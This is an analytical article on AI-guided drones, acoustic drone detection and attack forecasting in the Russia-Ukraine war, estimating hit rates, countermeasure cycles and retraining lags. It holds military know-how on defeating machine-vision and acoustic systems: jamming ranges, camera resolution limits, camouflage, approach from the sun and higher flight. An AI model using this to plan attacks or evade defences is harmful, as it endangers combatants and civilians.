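The Russian Telegram channel Ghost_Malleus_Maleficarum, which analyses Ukrainian drones, puts the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Russians have no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, but they see more of the drones that arrive than of those that crash on the way, so the estimate is likely to be too high. They may also want to alarm their own commanders into acting.

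That rate is hard to reconcile with other figures. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance. If 80% had hit, that would be about 2,700 hits a month. The count for May was 130 mid-range strikes on supply vehicles. That count covers an earlier month and only one kind of target, and it may omit many strikes that nobody filmed, but a twentyfold gap is still a good reason to doubt that 80% of the Hornets launched hit something.

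### Falling hit rates and the need for tuning

Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Ukraine's Brave1 cluster, said in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing. Hardly any of the drones had AI guidance, so the decline is almost certainly not evidence that AI-guided drones were becoming less accurate.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, or about 0.5%. She cautioned that the true number might be much higher, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. If 0.5% of drones hit 75% of the time and the rest hit 15% of the time, the overall hit rate is 15.3%. If the AI-enhanced drones then missed every target, the overall rate would fall only to 14.9%.

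Makarchuk's remark is better evidence that piloted drones were hitting less often because of jamming and other defences. An official told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. CSIS's figure of 10–15% a year later is lower still, though the two figures may not cover the same pilots or drones. Falling hit rates for piloted drones make AI guidance look better by comparison, even if the AI doesn't improve.

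In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that drones with machine learning could do tasks they had trained for but couldn't adapt to battlefield conditions without human intelligence and fine-tuning. Neither army was yet using them at scale. According to Bondar, Ukrainian developers often retrain models for one sector of the front and one type of drone, because a quiet sector full of dugouts looks different from one where infantry crosses open ground. A drone that moves to another sector may therefore lose accuracy even if the enemy does nothing new.

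Tuning also includes setting up the drone and training its pilot. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest had collapsed by June. He blames a company that sold cheap kits without training. Units configured them badly, saw them miss and concluded that the guidance didn't work. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, which gives him a reason to blame that company, but The Strategist also reports that many manufacturers rushed out AI targeting systems earlier in the war and that not all of them worked.

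By July 2026, the defence writer David Axe was arguing that AI guidance had "largely solved" the jamming problem for Ukrainian drone units. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on mid-range drones. The number of Hornets in use supports the claim that the technology has spread, but it is much weaker evidence about how often each drone hits its target.

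Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, told The Strategist that the industry needs standard benchmarks for how AI-enabled drones perform in combat. A useful benchmark would record how many drones took off, how many locked on and from what distance, and how many hit, with separate monthly figures for each kind of target and weather. Changes in the monthly share of locks that ended in hits would show whether the guidance itself was losing accuracy.

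### Wider jamming, nets and interceptors

Russia's most direct counter to terminal guidance is to break the radio link before the pilot can lock on to a target. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in summer 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch. Terminal guidance does not help a pilot who loses the video before finding a target. Cruise control can carry the drone through a belt of jamming, but the pilot needs a clear link on the far side to choose a target.

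The pilot needs to lock on before the drone comes within the jammer's range. If the jammer reaches 300 metres and the pilot can lock on from 500, there are 200 metres to spare, or eight seconds at 90 kilometres an hour. If the jammer reaches 600 metres, there is no margin. But doubling a jammer's range over open ground takes roughly four times the power. Jamming also affects friendly drones, and the transmitters are easy to find and destroy, as Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* points out.

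Developers have responded by trying to lock on from further away. RBC-Ukraine gives the range of TFL-1 as the last 400–500 metres, and DroneXL (2026) reported in July that an operator could designate a target from up to 1,000 metres. The camera often limits this range. A Ukrainian National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when a target covers only a few pixels.

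With the 1,920-pixel camera from the earlier example, a 7-metre truck is 23 pixels long at 500 metres and 12 at 1,000 metres. Many FPV drones still carry cheap analogue cameras with much lower resolution. If the picture has only 600 usable pixels across, the truck is 7 pixels long at 500 metres and fewer than 4 at 1,000 metres. A zoom lens would help, but it costs more and makes the target easier to lose when the drone shakes. Russia can therefore use a stronger jammer to force Ukraine to buy better cameras for drones that fly only once.

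Nets and cages stop a drone after its software has guided it to the target, so retraining the software will not get the drone through them. A drone that explodes against a net 2 metres above a truck has missed, even if the tracker followed the truck perfectly.

Interceptors, which attack the drone itself, increasingly use the same kind of guidance. Russia's Yolka interceptor has machine vision but no warhead, and destroys drones by ramming them. According to Meduza, it works less well when its crew launches it toward the sun. An attacker who learned this could try to approach from the direction of the sun.

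Ukraine's interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones from November 2025, according to a New York Times report by Maria Varenikova reproduced by JL (2026). The strikes show that the method works in the air, though they are few compared with the more than 400 such drones Russia reportedly builds each day. Euromaidan Press suggests that Russia could respond by changing flight patterns or programming drones to swerve when an interceptor approaches. A sudden swerve would be much harder for a tracker and its flight controller to handle than for a recognition model, since a Shahed looks much the same whichever way it turns.

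### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming without any AI. It unreels a thin glass cable that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Because a person steers it all the way to the target, there is no recognition model to retrain or for the enemy to fool with paint. The pilot may also notice a badly hidden vehicle that software would miss.

Russia began using these fibre-optic drones widely in 2024, and they eventually helped it retake most of the territory Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region. The Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that both armies had then turned towards fibre rather than machine vision, which still had problems. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre was "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations.

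Fibre-optic drones have kept spreading. In early 2026, Russian crews were laying fibre-optic "sleeper" drones beside Ukrainian supply roads and activating them when a vehicle approached, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A radio-controlled drone would be exposed to jamming the whole time it was parked. Meduza reports that Hezbollah has used almost nothing but fibre-optic drones against Israeli forces.

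Fibre is better for short flights where a pilot can give a drone full attention, but its cable limits the range and each drone needs a pilot until impact. Terminal guidance suits longer flights. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, says AI targeting is most effective 40–120 kilometres away, against fixed and valuable targets such as radars. Friendly troops are less likely to be in the way at that distance. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War likewise said that terminal guidance normally works on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances.

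### Russian AI-guided drones

Russia put automatic lock-on into service before Ukraine did, on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023. It apparently abandoned the feature after glitches that winter, according to Breaking Defense. The Institute for the Study of War found that combat footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers but not going after camouflaged targets. One would expect this if the software needed a clear view, although crews may simply not have published their failures.

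Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in May 2025. An operator chooses the target, and the drone can fly to it without satellite navigation or a link to its operator, using stored maps and image recognition. The same month, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described another Russian drone that flew in groups of up to six. It reportedly found and selected targets itself and could strike without human approval. The drones had coloured wings so that they could recognise one another. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, but in test configurations.

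By August 2026, new versions of two Russian strike drones, the Geran Seeker and the Molniya, were using onboard AI to recognise targets and steer the final approach, which reduced their need for a radio link. Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that they were used extensively, according to The Strategist. The drones also carry mesh radios, which pass the signal from one drone to the next, so a jammer that blocks one path may not cut the link.

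No comparable hit rates exist for the Russian drones. Hipp, whose company has collected data from Russian ZALA drones, says their AI is "getting better and better", but Hipp sells AI to Ukraine's side and benefits if customers worry about Russia's. The Institute for the Study of War argued in 2025 that Russia lacked an integrated system like Delta for collecting front-line data and training models on it. If so, the lack of such a system should hurt recognition more than tracking, because a tracker doesn't need new footage each time Ukraine changes how its vehicles look.

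### Whether terminal guidance slowed decay

Terminal guidance has probably made drones' accuracy over the last few hundred metres decline more slowly as the enemy adapts. Over that distance, a piloted drone depended on radio frequencies that the enemy can learn to jam within weeks, while a tracker depends on an unbroken view of one object. Russia can block that view with smoke, but the smoke has to be in the right place during the few seconds of the attack. Repainting its whole fleet will achieve little.

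Trackers lose accuracy more slowly than recognition models, but they can be harder to fix. Engineers can retrain a recognition model on new pictures if it misses striped trucks, but that doesn't always work when smoke or a sharp turn defeats a tracker. They may have to fit the drones with a thermal camera or a faster flight controller instead.

The advantage also shrinks as developers use software for more of the search. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it planned to add automatic targeting, in which neural networks find targets as well as follow them. ZIR and the Hornet already do this, although Ukrainian crews normally leave the decision to strike to a person. Automatic search would let one operator manage more drones and would allow attacks where no radio link works. But a drone that finds its own targets needs a model that can recognize them as they currently look, so the enemy can again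 reduce accuracy with paint, nets and decoys. If jamming cuts the radio link, an operator cannot point out targets the software has missed.

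## Zvook's listening posts and forecasts of drone attacks

Drones can't fly without making noise, so microphones can pick them up. Zvook, named after the Ukrainian word for "sound", is a network of microphones that detects Russian drones, missiles, helicopters and planes. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of it and then updates every station remotely. This is the best-documented retraining cycle of the war, though the documentation is thin.

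### From a microphone to an alert

Volunteers started Zvook in 2022 because radar often fails to detect low-flying cruise missiles. One of them, Pavlo Tsiupka, describes it in Ukrainska Pravda's *Hear and destroy* (2023) as a digital version of the posts where people with excellent hearing once listened for aircraft.

Each station has a microphone, a curved mirror about half a metre across that focuses sound on it, and a computer the size of a shoebox. Many stations stand on mobile-phone towers. According to CSIS, the stations detect drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and cruise missiles up to 6.9 kilometres away.

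Software turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, pitch runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows loudness. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026), a study by researchers with ties to Zvook, used 9-second clips. In the study's simpler set-up, the software measured loudness in 128 pitch bands every 16 milliseconds, producing a picture about 560 columns wide and 128 rows high.

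A propeller appears in this picture as a stack of evenly spaced horizontal lines. If a two-bladed propeller turns 100 times a second, a blade passes 200 times a second and produces a tone at 200 hertz, with fainter tones at 400 hertz, 600 hertz and so on. Wind appears mostly as a smear along the bottom. A neural network of the kind that recognises trucks in photographs can therefore learn to recognise engines. It first separates possible threats from cars, birds and people, then sorts them into types such as helicopters, cruise missiles and petrol-engined drones.

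The alert appears on Delta, the army's shared map, with the target's type, location and direction of travel. The latest stations also measure the direction a sound comes from, so two of them can locate an aircraft by where their bearings cross. Ukraine keeps many radars switched off until a Zvook alert justifies turning them on, because radar signals could attract a Russian attack.

### What the published figures mean

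In 2025 CSIS reported a price of about $500 per station, a false-positive rate of 1.6% and a typical delay of 12 seconds before a detection appears on Delta. Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* attributes the same price and delay to The Times, so those two figures may not be new measurements.

The 1.6% is probably the share of alerts that are wrong, which would mean a precision of 98.4%. It could also be the share of clips without aircraft that the model wrongly flags, but that would produce far more false alarms. Each station records 9,600 nine-second clips a day. Dmytro Believtsov, whose voice-cloning company Respeecher built the model, told Ukrainska Pravda that enemy aircraft make up about 0.1% of the recorded data, so about 10 of those clips would contain an aircraft. If the model wrongly flagged 1.6% of the others, each station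 would raise about 150 false alarms a day, and air-defence crews would soon ignore it. CSIS doesn't give the recall, so the figure doesn't show how many aircraft the stations miss.

Newer reports update the size of the network but not its error rate or delay. *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NATO's mission supporting Ukraine (NSATU), says Zvook covers about 30,000 square kilometres, or 5% of the country. CSIS had reported 20,000 square kilometres. However, the paper relies on press articles, including UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*, which gives the same 5% figure.

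Euromaidan Press' *Zvook covers Ukraine's skies for under €50 million* makes a much larger claim, that the sensors cover Ukraine at heights up to 1,000 metres. A station that covers 200 degrees out to 4.8 kilometres monitors about 40 square kilometres, so the whole country would need some 15,000 stations. Sky Fortress, a separate Ukrainian network, has 14,000 sensors, and the claim may well include them. Sources often confuse the two networks, and Strategy&Future's *Akustyczny system wykrywania BSP w Ukrainie* (2026), a Polish bulletin, treats them as a single system.

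### From four months to one week

Zvook's developers trained their first model on recordings from the internet, many of them phone videos of missiles passing close overhead. A distant missile picked up by an acoustic mirror and a good microphone sounds different from those recordings, which the developers recognised as distribution shift. Early versions detected targets correctly only about half the time.

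To fix the model, the team needed recordings from its own stations. But the software automatically saved only the flights it recognised, so it did not save the recordings the team most needed. Two soldiers spent long hours listening to the audio and sending corrections, and a labelling company worked through hundreds more hours of audio. It took four months to collect enough recordings of overflights to run the system automatically. The model also mistook mooing cows for missiles, which took another month to correct because the team could find few recordings of cows.

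By 2025 the Zvook team had a working network of listening posts. A new type of drone usually resembles one the model can already detect. If one post misses it, radar or a neighbouring post may show when it passed, so a person can find the right minute of audio.

The week that CSIS reports covers only collecting recordings, so the full retraining lag is probably longer. CSIS doesn't say how long training and testing take, how soon the team notices a new drone, or how accurate the updated model is.

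The time Zvook needs to learn a new drone's sound must also depend on how often Russia flies it. In May 2026 Russia was launching 10–12 jet-powered drones a day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). If each passed five stations and each station recorded it for a minute, a week would produce about six hours of sound. But Russia is publicly known to have used the Iranian Shahed-238, an earlier jet drone, against Ukraine only once. One flight would provide a few minutes of audio at most, so a rare drone takes longer to learn, though it also does less damage in the meantime.

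### Why a listening post is easier to update

A listening post, unlike an attack drone, survives and keeps recording. It also stays in one place, so the model can learn the sounds of the traffic, animals and machinery around it.

Engineers can also update every station's software over the network instead of loading it onto drones one by one. Stations on phone towers have electricity and a data connection, and Militarnyi describes others with batteries, solar panels and satellite links. With this power, a station can also run a larger model than the cheap chip on an expendable drone can.

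Recognising aircraft by sound is also a narrower task than recognising vehicles from the air. The tower recordings in the study by Vilhurin and colleagues contain only four classes of aircraft plus background noise. A crew can repaint a truck in a day, but making a drone sound much different usually means changing its engine or propeller.

### Higher flights and jet engines

Russia has changed how high its drones fly and which engines they use. Shaheds first flew low enough for Ukrainian crews to find them by sound and shoot them down with machine guns. Alexey Boyarski, a physicist at Leiden University, said in June 2025 that Russia responded by flying them above 2,000 metres (Fiorenza, *Russian Shahed loitering munitions fight escalating ‘sword and shield' battle*). *Shahed drones now dive like missiles* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) puts their cruising height at 2,500–2,800 metres.

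The guns were probably the main reason, since they are effective only up to about 1 kilometre, according to RBC-Ukraine. But flying higher also takes a drone further from the microphones. If a station's range is 4.8 kilometres in every direction, it can detect a drone at a height of 2,500 metres only within 4.1 kilometres along the ground, which reduces the area it covers by about 27%. The real loss may be larger, because Zvook claims coverage only up to a height of 1,000 metres. Retraining can help a model pick out faint sounds, but not sounds the microphone never recorded.

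Russia's switch to jet engines began in earnest in June 2025, when wreckage of the jet-powered Geran-3 was first found in Ukraine. Russia wants jets to make up half of its Shahed-type production. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* attributes the switch to piston-engined drones becoming less effective, so the jets are a countermeasure to Ukraine's defences as a whole rather than to its microphones specifically.

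A jet drone's high-pitched whine differs from a propeller's hum and makes acoustic detection harder, according to Army Recognition, which gives no figure for how much harder. Zvook may cope better than this suggests because its developers trained it from the start on cruise missiles, which also have jet engines. *Fast and almost invisible* (Sliemzina, 2026) reports that people in Kharkiv said the new drones sounded like missiles, and the model might also mistake them for missiles. That would be much better than missing a drone, but it could lead a commander to fire an expensive missile at it.

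The speed of the drones is a more serious problem. Sound takes about 14 seconds to travel 4.8 kilometres, and the alert may take another 12. In those 26 seconds, a drone flying straight towards the station at 200 kilometres an hour covers 1.4 kilometres and is still a minute away. At 450 kilometres an hour, the speed an air-defence soldier near Kharkiv gave Sliemzina, it covers 3.3 kilometres and is only 12 seconds away. Ukraine can gain time by placing stations further forward, but not by retraining the model.

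The only published figure for how deliberately changing a drone's sound affects detection accuracy comes from the Sky Fortress network. Russian attempts to alter the drones' noise reduced its accuracy by only 3%, according to UNITED24 Media, which interviewed an engineer on the project. The article doesn't explain what Russia altered, how accuracy was measured, or whether the 3% was the loss before or after retraining. The figure is encouraging, but it can't be applied to Zvook or to jet engines.

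### A test on recordings from the front

There are much better measurements for small drones, such as FPVs and Mavics. Vilhurin and colleagues used more than 300,000 clips from Zvook's microphones. Some of these microphones are 10–40 metres up on towers and mostly pick up long-range drones and aircraft. Others are about a metre above the ground near the front, surrounded by voices, music and machinery. The researchers wanted to detect small drones with the ground microphones, for which they had far less data.

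The training recordings came from field tests away from combat. The validation recordings were made in winter, partly in combat zones. The test recordings were made in spring, entirely in combat zones and at locations new to the models. The team compared Zvook's existing model with a new pair of models whose scores it combined. Both were trained on the full set of training recordings.

| | Existing model, winter | Existing model, spring | New pair, winter | New pair, spring |
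|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.2% | 81.6% | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| Recall | 93.7% | 59.9% | 97.0% | 73.9% |
| F1 score | 96.4% | 69.1% | 98.2% | 82.2% |

The existing model missed about 6% of the drone clips in winter and 40% in spring. The new pair recovered 13 of the 27 points that the existing model's F1 score had lost, without any training on spring recordings. (The study's headline improvement, from 55.4%, uses a publicly available outside model as its starting point, so it doesn't measure how far Zvook's own model improved.)

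Much of the recovery came from mixing background noise into the training clips, so the network had to detect drones through it. In one series of experiments, this raised the spring F1 score from 59.7% to 75.6% but lowered the winter score from 96.2% to 83.2%. An engineer with only the winter recordings would probably have rejected the method that helped most in spring. The towers' recordings of larger aircraft also helped. A network trained only on the few front-line clips detected almost no drones.

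The results also make the one-week claim more believable. The new pair scored 81.1% in spring after training on 441 clips of small drones, about an hour of sound, and only a point higher with ten times as many clips. If a new drone flies often, Zvook could easily record an hour of it in a week. But the 441 clips worked only alongside many hours of other recordings, which Zvook already had and a new project would lack.

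This was distribution shift, but it's hard to say how much of it the enemy caused, because season, location and the share of combat recordings all changed between the two sets. The team's analysis suggests that the surroundings were responsible, since the background noise changed much more than the sound of the drones. The winter scores are also somewhat too high, because the team used that set to choose its settings. The study also doesn't test the fix that Zvook uses in practice. That would require adding new spring recordings to the training data and testing the model on later ones.

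### Forecasting the next attack

A microphone can detect a drone only once it is in the air. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a model that uses past attacks and weather to forecast which types of drone Russia will send, to which areas and in which time windows. In October 2026, the model was ready to be connected to the army's systems, and a second tool, which ranks artillery plans, was in trials.

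Such a model can learn from Russian habits. Ukrainska Pravda's *Latest technologies from Ukrainian developers to protect the sky* (2024) reports that a Ukrainian military blogger complained in 2024 about drones that "fly the same route every night". Zvook's developers were already placing stations along the routes they expected missiles to take. Weather is also useful for forecasting, since strong wind or fog makes small drones hard to fly regardless of what Russian commanders want.

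Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat told RBC-Ukraine that Russian planners study satellite images, Ukrainian air-defence positions and the weather to pick the heights and routes where they will lose the fewest drones. If Ukraine moves its defences because of a forecast, it changes the information on which Russia bases its next attack.

Suppose Russia sends 80 drones a week to a northern sector and 20 to a southern one. Ukraine has one interceptor team, which stops half of the drones in whichever sector it is covering. If it divides its time equally, it stops 25 a week. If it follows the forecast and stays in the north, it stops 40. Russia notices the losses and switches to sending 80 drones south and 20 north. The team, still in the north, now stops only 10 a week, fewer than the 25 it would have stopped without a forecast.

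As with the repainted trucks, Russia can learn to evade the forecast only by counting its losses, and it can change a launch time or a route overnight, much faster than it can fit a new engine. Ukraine can protect itself by following the forecast only some of the time. A team that spends 60% of its nights in the north stops 28 drones a week before the switch and 22 after it. A forecast that Russia has learned to evade may still be useful if Russia had a good reason to prefer the north and now has to attack somewhere less valuable.

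Vivdych reports that the developers tested the model on real data. Neither NATO nor Ukraine's defence ministry appears to have published an evaluation. A fair test would be to train the model on earlier attacks, use it to forecast later ones, and compare its forecasts with those of a simple rule such as "the same places as last week". If Russian drones do repeat their routes, that rule may be hard to beat.

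A good result on past attacks wouldn't show how well the forecasts work once the army acts on them, because Russia had no reason to evade them when those attacks took place. Forecasts in use are harder to score, because if Russia calls off an attack after seeing interceptors move into position, the forecast that prevented it counts as a false alarm. The army could instead give the forecasts to randomly chosen sectors and compare the damage there with the damage in the others. If the benefit shrank from month to month, Russia would probably be adapting.

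## How fast countermeasures and retraining follow each other

Zvook's team needs about a week to collect recordings of a new drone, and Maven's contractors retrained models overnight. Whether that is fast enough depends on how soon the enemy adapts again. A team that takes four weeks to respond to a countermeasure loses little if the enemy keeps using it for six months, but never catches up if the enemy introduces a new one every two weeks.

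### What the reported intervals measure

The figure of eight weeks comes from an electronic-warfare conference described in Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023). Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of the Royal Air Force said that anyone producing version 1.1 of a product had eight weeks to deliver version 1.2. Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and entrepreneur, said there that every drone in the presentation would be obsolete within two months. The discussion was about drones, radio links and jamming, not AI models.

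Other estimates run from two weeks to six months. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the US think tank CNA, concluded in summer 2025 that both armies were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to David Axe's 2026 article for CEPA. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put it at a few months, and sometimes a few weeks, for example when Russia experiments with radio frequencies. Nick Reynolds suggested "maybe a six week learning cycle" in RUSI's *UK firm supports Ukrainian armed forces in drone tech race* (2024). According to a RUSI analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks.

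At the long end, Matlack and Gill expect drones to be vulnerable to new countermeasures six months after they are produced (*Teaching Humans in the Loop*). The most recent estimate, and the vaguest, is from September 2026, when Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, said that technology at the front can change within several months (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*).

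These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Crawford's eight weeks is how long a manufacturer has before its product needs an update. Bendett's range is how long developers take to bring out something new, and Matlack and Gill's six months is how long a finished drone stays hard to counter. For a recognition model, the countermeasure interval would be the time between enemy changes that lower its accuracy, so new jamming frequencies wouldn't count.

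Radio settings probably also change faster than what appears on camera, because an operator can switch frequency in minutes, while an army needs weeks to repaint thousands of trucks. The interval for recognition models may therefore be towards the long end of the range, but nobody has published dates for two successive changes that lowered the same model's accuracy.

In one case from Axe's article, Russian armoured vehicles advanced from October 2025 under thick fog, which hid them from the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to many of its drones. Russian gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December and fell to about 10 by the end of the month. Axe credits the thermal cameras for the drop, though an offensive can slow down for many reasons. If Axe is right, Ukraine took one to three months to adapt, mainly by changing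 hardware.

### Guided shells and bombs under jamming

The sharpest reported decline is that of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, gives its success rate as 70% when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, credits the figures to Jack Watling of RUSI.

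Patt gave the same percentages when he spoke to the subcommittee that day but said the fall took "a matter of a few months", according to the transcript, House Armed Services Committee's *Too Critical to Fail* (2024). The written text also gives about three months as the time before Ukrainian radios need reprogramming, while the transcript gives about three weeks. At least one figure in each pair must be a mistake.

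Confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained in 2024 support the slower timeline. In early 2023, observers saw more than 50% of Excalibur shells hit their targets. Over the next several months, the share fell below 10%. According to the assessments, the final rate is uncertain because crews fired far fewer shells later and many landed unobserved. Still, the drop was large enough that Ukraine stopped using the shell.

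The collapse in the Excalibur shell's accuracy shows how quickly Russia can learn to jam a navigation signal, but Excalibur has no recognition model. One jammer can affect every shell that passes through its beam, while camouflage paint protects only the vehicle it is on. A recognition model's accuracy would therefore probably fall more gradually, as the enemy painted more of its vehicles.

JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, is a closer parallel to retraining because its makers issued an update. Ukraine introduced it in February 2023, and success rates dropped within weeks. Improved guidance systems arrived in May, but Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached a low in July. If the first drop came in March, the update followed about two months later, and the Russian countermeasures were perhaps three or four months apart. The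 hit rate was still above 60% for much of the year, so the average was much better than the low points.

Patt also says in written testimony that a new weapon has only about two weeks at peak efficiency before countermeasures emerge. That can't be a general rule. Ukraine first received the GBU-39, a small guided bomb, in November 2023, and assessments written by April 2024 found that nearly 90% of those dropped had hit their targets. Testimony about failing weapons is more likely to mention the ones that fail quickly.

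### The missing accuracy series

No before-and-after series of this kind is public for a recognition model. The closest is the test of Zvook's existing model, whose F1 score was 27 points lower on spring recordings than on winter ones. However, the background noise had changed much more between those recordings than the drones had.

Published figures do show a recovery for air defence as a whole. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine was stopping 50–60% of Russia's jet-powered drones at the start of summer 2026 and nearly 80% a few months later. Better recognition may have contributed, but so may faster interceptors, more crews and better tactics.

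### Average accuracy over a cycle

Without measurements, simple arithmetic can at least show what matters. Suppose a model has accuracy H after an update and a lower accuracy W after the enemy introduces a countermeasure. A new countermeasure appears every T days, and the team needs L days to get an updated model working at the front. As long as L is shorter than T, each cycle consists of L days at accuracy W and T − L days at accuracy H. The average is therefore (W × L + H × (T − L)) / T, which simplifies to:

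H − (H − W) × L/T

The last part is the loss, which equals the size of the drop multiplied by the share of time the model is out of date. With invented values H = 80%, W = 40% and T = 42 days, average accuracy is about 73% with a lag of 7 days, 67% with 14 days, and 53% with 28 days. The table applies the same H and W to the range of intervals that experts have reported, though most of those intervals are for other technology.

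| Time between countermeasures | 1-week lag | 2-week lag | 4-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 60% | 40% | 40% or less |
| 6 weeks | 73% | 67% | 53% |
| 8 weeks | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 months | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| 6 months | 78% | 77% | 74% |

If the enemy adapts only twice a year, cutting the retraining lag from four weeks to one gains about 4 points of accuracy, which may not justify much extra expense. If the enemy adapts every six weeks, the same cut gains 20 points. An army that doesn't know T, the time between enemy adaptations, can't tell how much accuracy it would gain from faster retraining.

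Only the ratio of L to T matters, so a team that halves its lag gains nothing if the enemy also starts changing its paint twice as often. That could well happen, because a faster update gives the enemy a reason to replace its paint scheme sooner. But the enemy would then have to pay for twice as much repainting.

When the lag is longer than the interval, every update arrives after the enemy has adopted its next disguise. Suppose the enemy adopts a new disguise every 42 days and the update for each one arrives 63 days after its adoption. If the enemy drops each disguise when it adopts the next, the model has never trained on the current one, and accuracy stays at 40% however good the updates are. If the enemy keeps the old disguises and adds new ones, the model is missing training on two of them half of the time and on one the rest of the time. If each of these halves accuracy, accuracy alternates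 between 20% and 40% and averages 30%. Working on several updates in parallel doesn't solve this, because each one still takes 63 days to arrive.

### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that the enemy repaints its whole fleet overnight. Suppose the share of repainted trucks rises steadily from zero to 100% over the 42 days. With a lag of 14 days, only a third of the trucks have the new paint when the update arrives, and the average accuracy is about 78% instead of 67%. With a lag of 28 days, it is about 71%. Doubling the lag now roughly quadruples the loss, from 2 percentage points to 9, because more trucks have the new paint during the extra days. But slow adoption gives the team fewer early pictures to train on.

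The enemy can also reuse old countermeasures. If the model still recognises last year's paint, the enemy gains nothing by using it again, and accuracy falls less than the formula predicts. If the model lost that ability during retraining, accuracy drops again, but the labelled pictures still exist, so retraining should be much quicker than the first time.

A model that generalises well to disguises it hasn't seen has a higher W. With a 28-day lag, raising W from 40% to 60% lifts the average from 53% to 67%, as much as halving the lag would. One way to raise W might be to use large models already trained on huge collections of pictures. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) found promising results for some ready-made detectors on military tasks, but concluded that training on the military's own kind of images is still crucial.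 The study tested military vehicles in general rather than familiar ones with new paint, so it doesn't show how large the drop from H to W would be.

### Where the days go

The retraining lag has six stages: noticing the problem, collecting examples, labelling them, training the model, testing it and installing it. *Arize Ai — AMMO*, a product page from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, also includes compiling among the things a retraining pipeline needs. Compiling converts the trained model into a form that a particular chip can run. A drone fleet with five kinds of chip needs five compiled versions, and engineers should check each one.

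Suppose a team takes 10 days to notice the problem, 7 to collect new data, 4 to label it, 1 to train the model, 3 to test it and 7 to install it, for a total of 32 days. With the earlier values, average accuracy is about 50%. Training the model instantly would raise average accuracy by 1 point, while noticing the problem in 2 days instead of 10 would raise it by almost 8. The real numbers will differ from team to team.

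Units install updates faster when the people who change the software work beside the drone pilots. Patt testified that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones have about 50% efficiency, while those that depend on companies struggle to reach 20%. Patt doesn't define efficiency, and units with their own programmers probably also have better pilots and more money, so the gap can't all be due to faster updates.

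### Noticing a change without labels

Labelling pictures is the surest way to measure a model's accuracy, but it takes time, so researchers have looked for signs of distribution shift in unlabelled pictures. Almansour and Tonguz tested this on the aerial photographs that had made their models less accurate. They ran each picture through a trained model and recorded the numbers it computes just before choosing a class. They then used statistical tests to compare the numbers for a batch of new pictures with those for familiar ones.

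The tests generally worked better on batches of 64 pictures than on batches of 16 or 32. The Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate even with 16, while another test missed most shifts until the batches were larger. Their performance also depended on the model and the collection of pictures.

Judging each picture separately takes only a few milliseconds but is much less reliable. In one set-up, six methods compared a familiar picture with one from the new collection and rated the new one as more unusual 71–77% of the time. If set to catch 95% of the new pictures, they would also flag 83–88% of the familiar ones.

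Even the batch tests were run under easy conditions, because every picture in a shifted batch came from the new collection. If 5% of trucks have new paint, a batch of 64 truck pictures contains only about three repainted trucks. A test on whole frames would work even less well, because a truck 27 pixels long hardly affects a picture 1,920 pixels wide. Such a test would raise an alarm at the first snowfall but probably miss the new paint.

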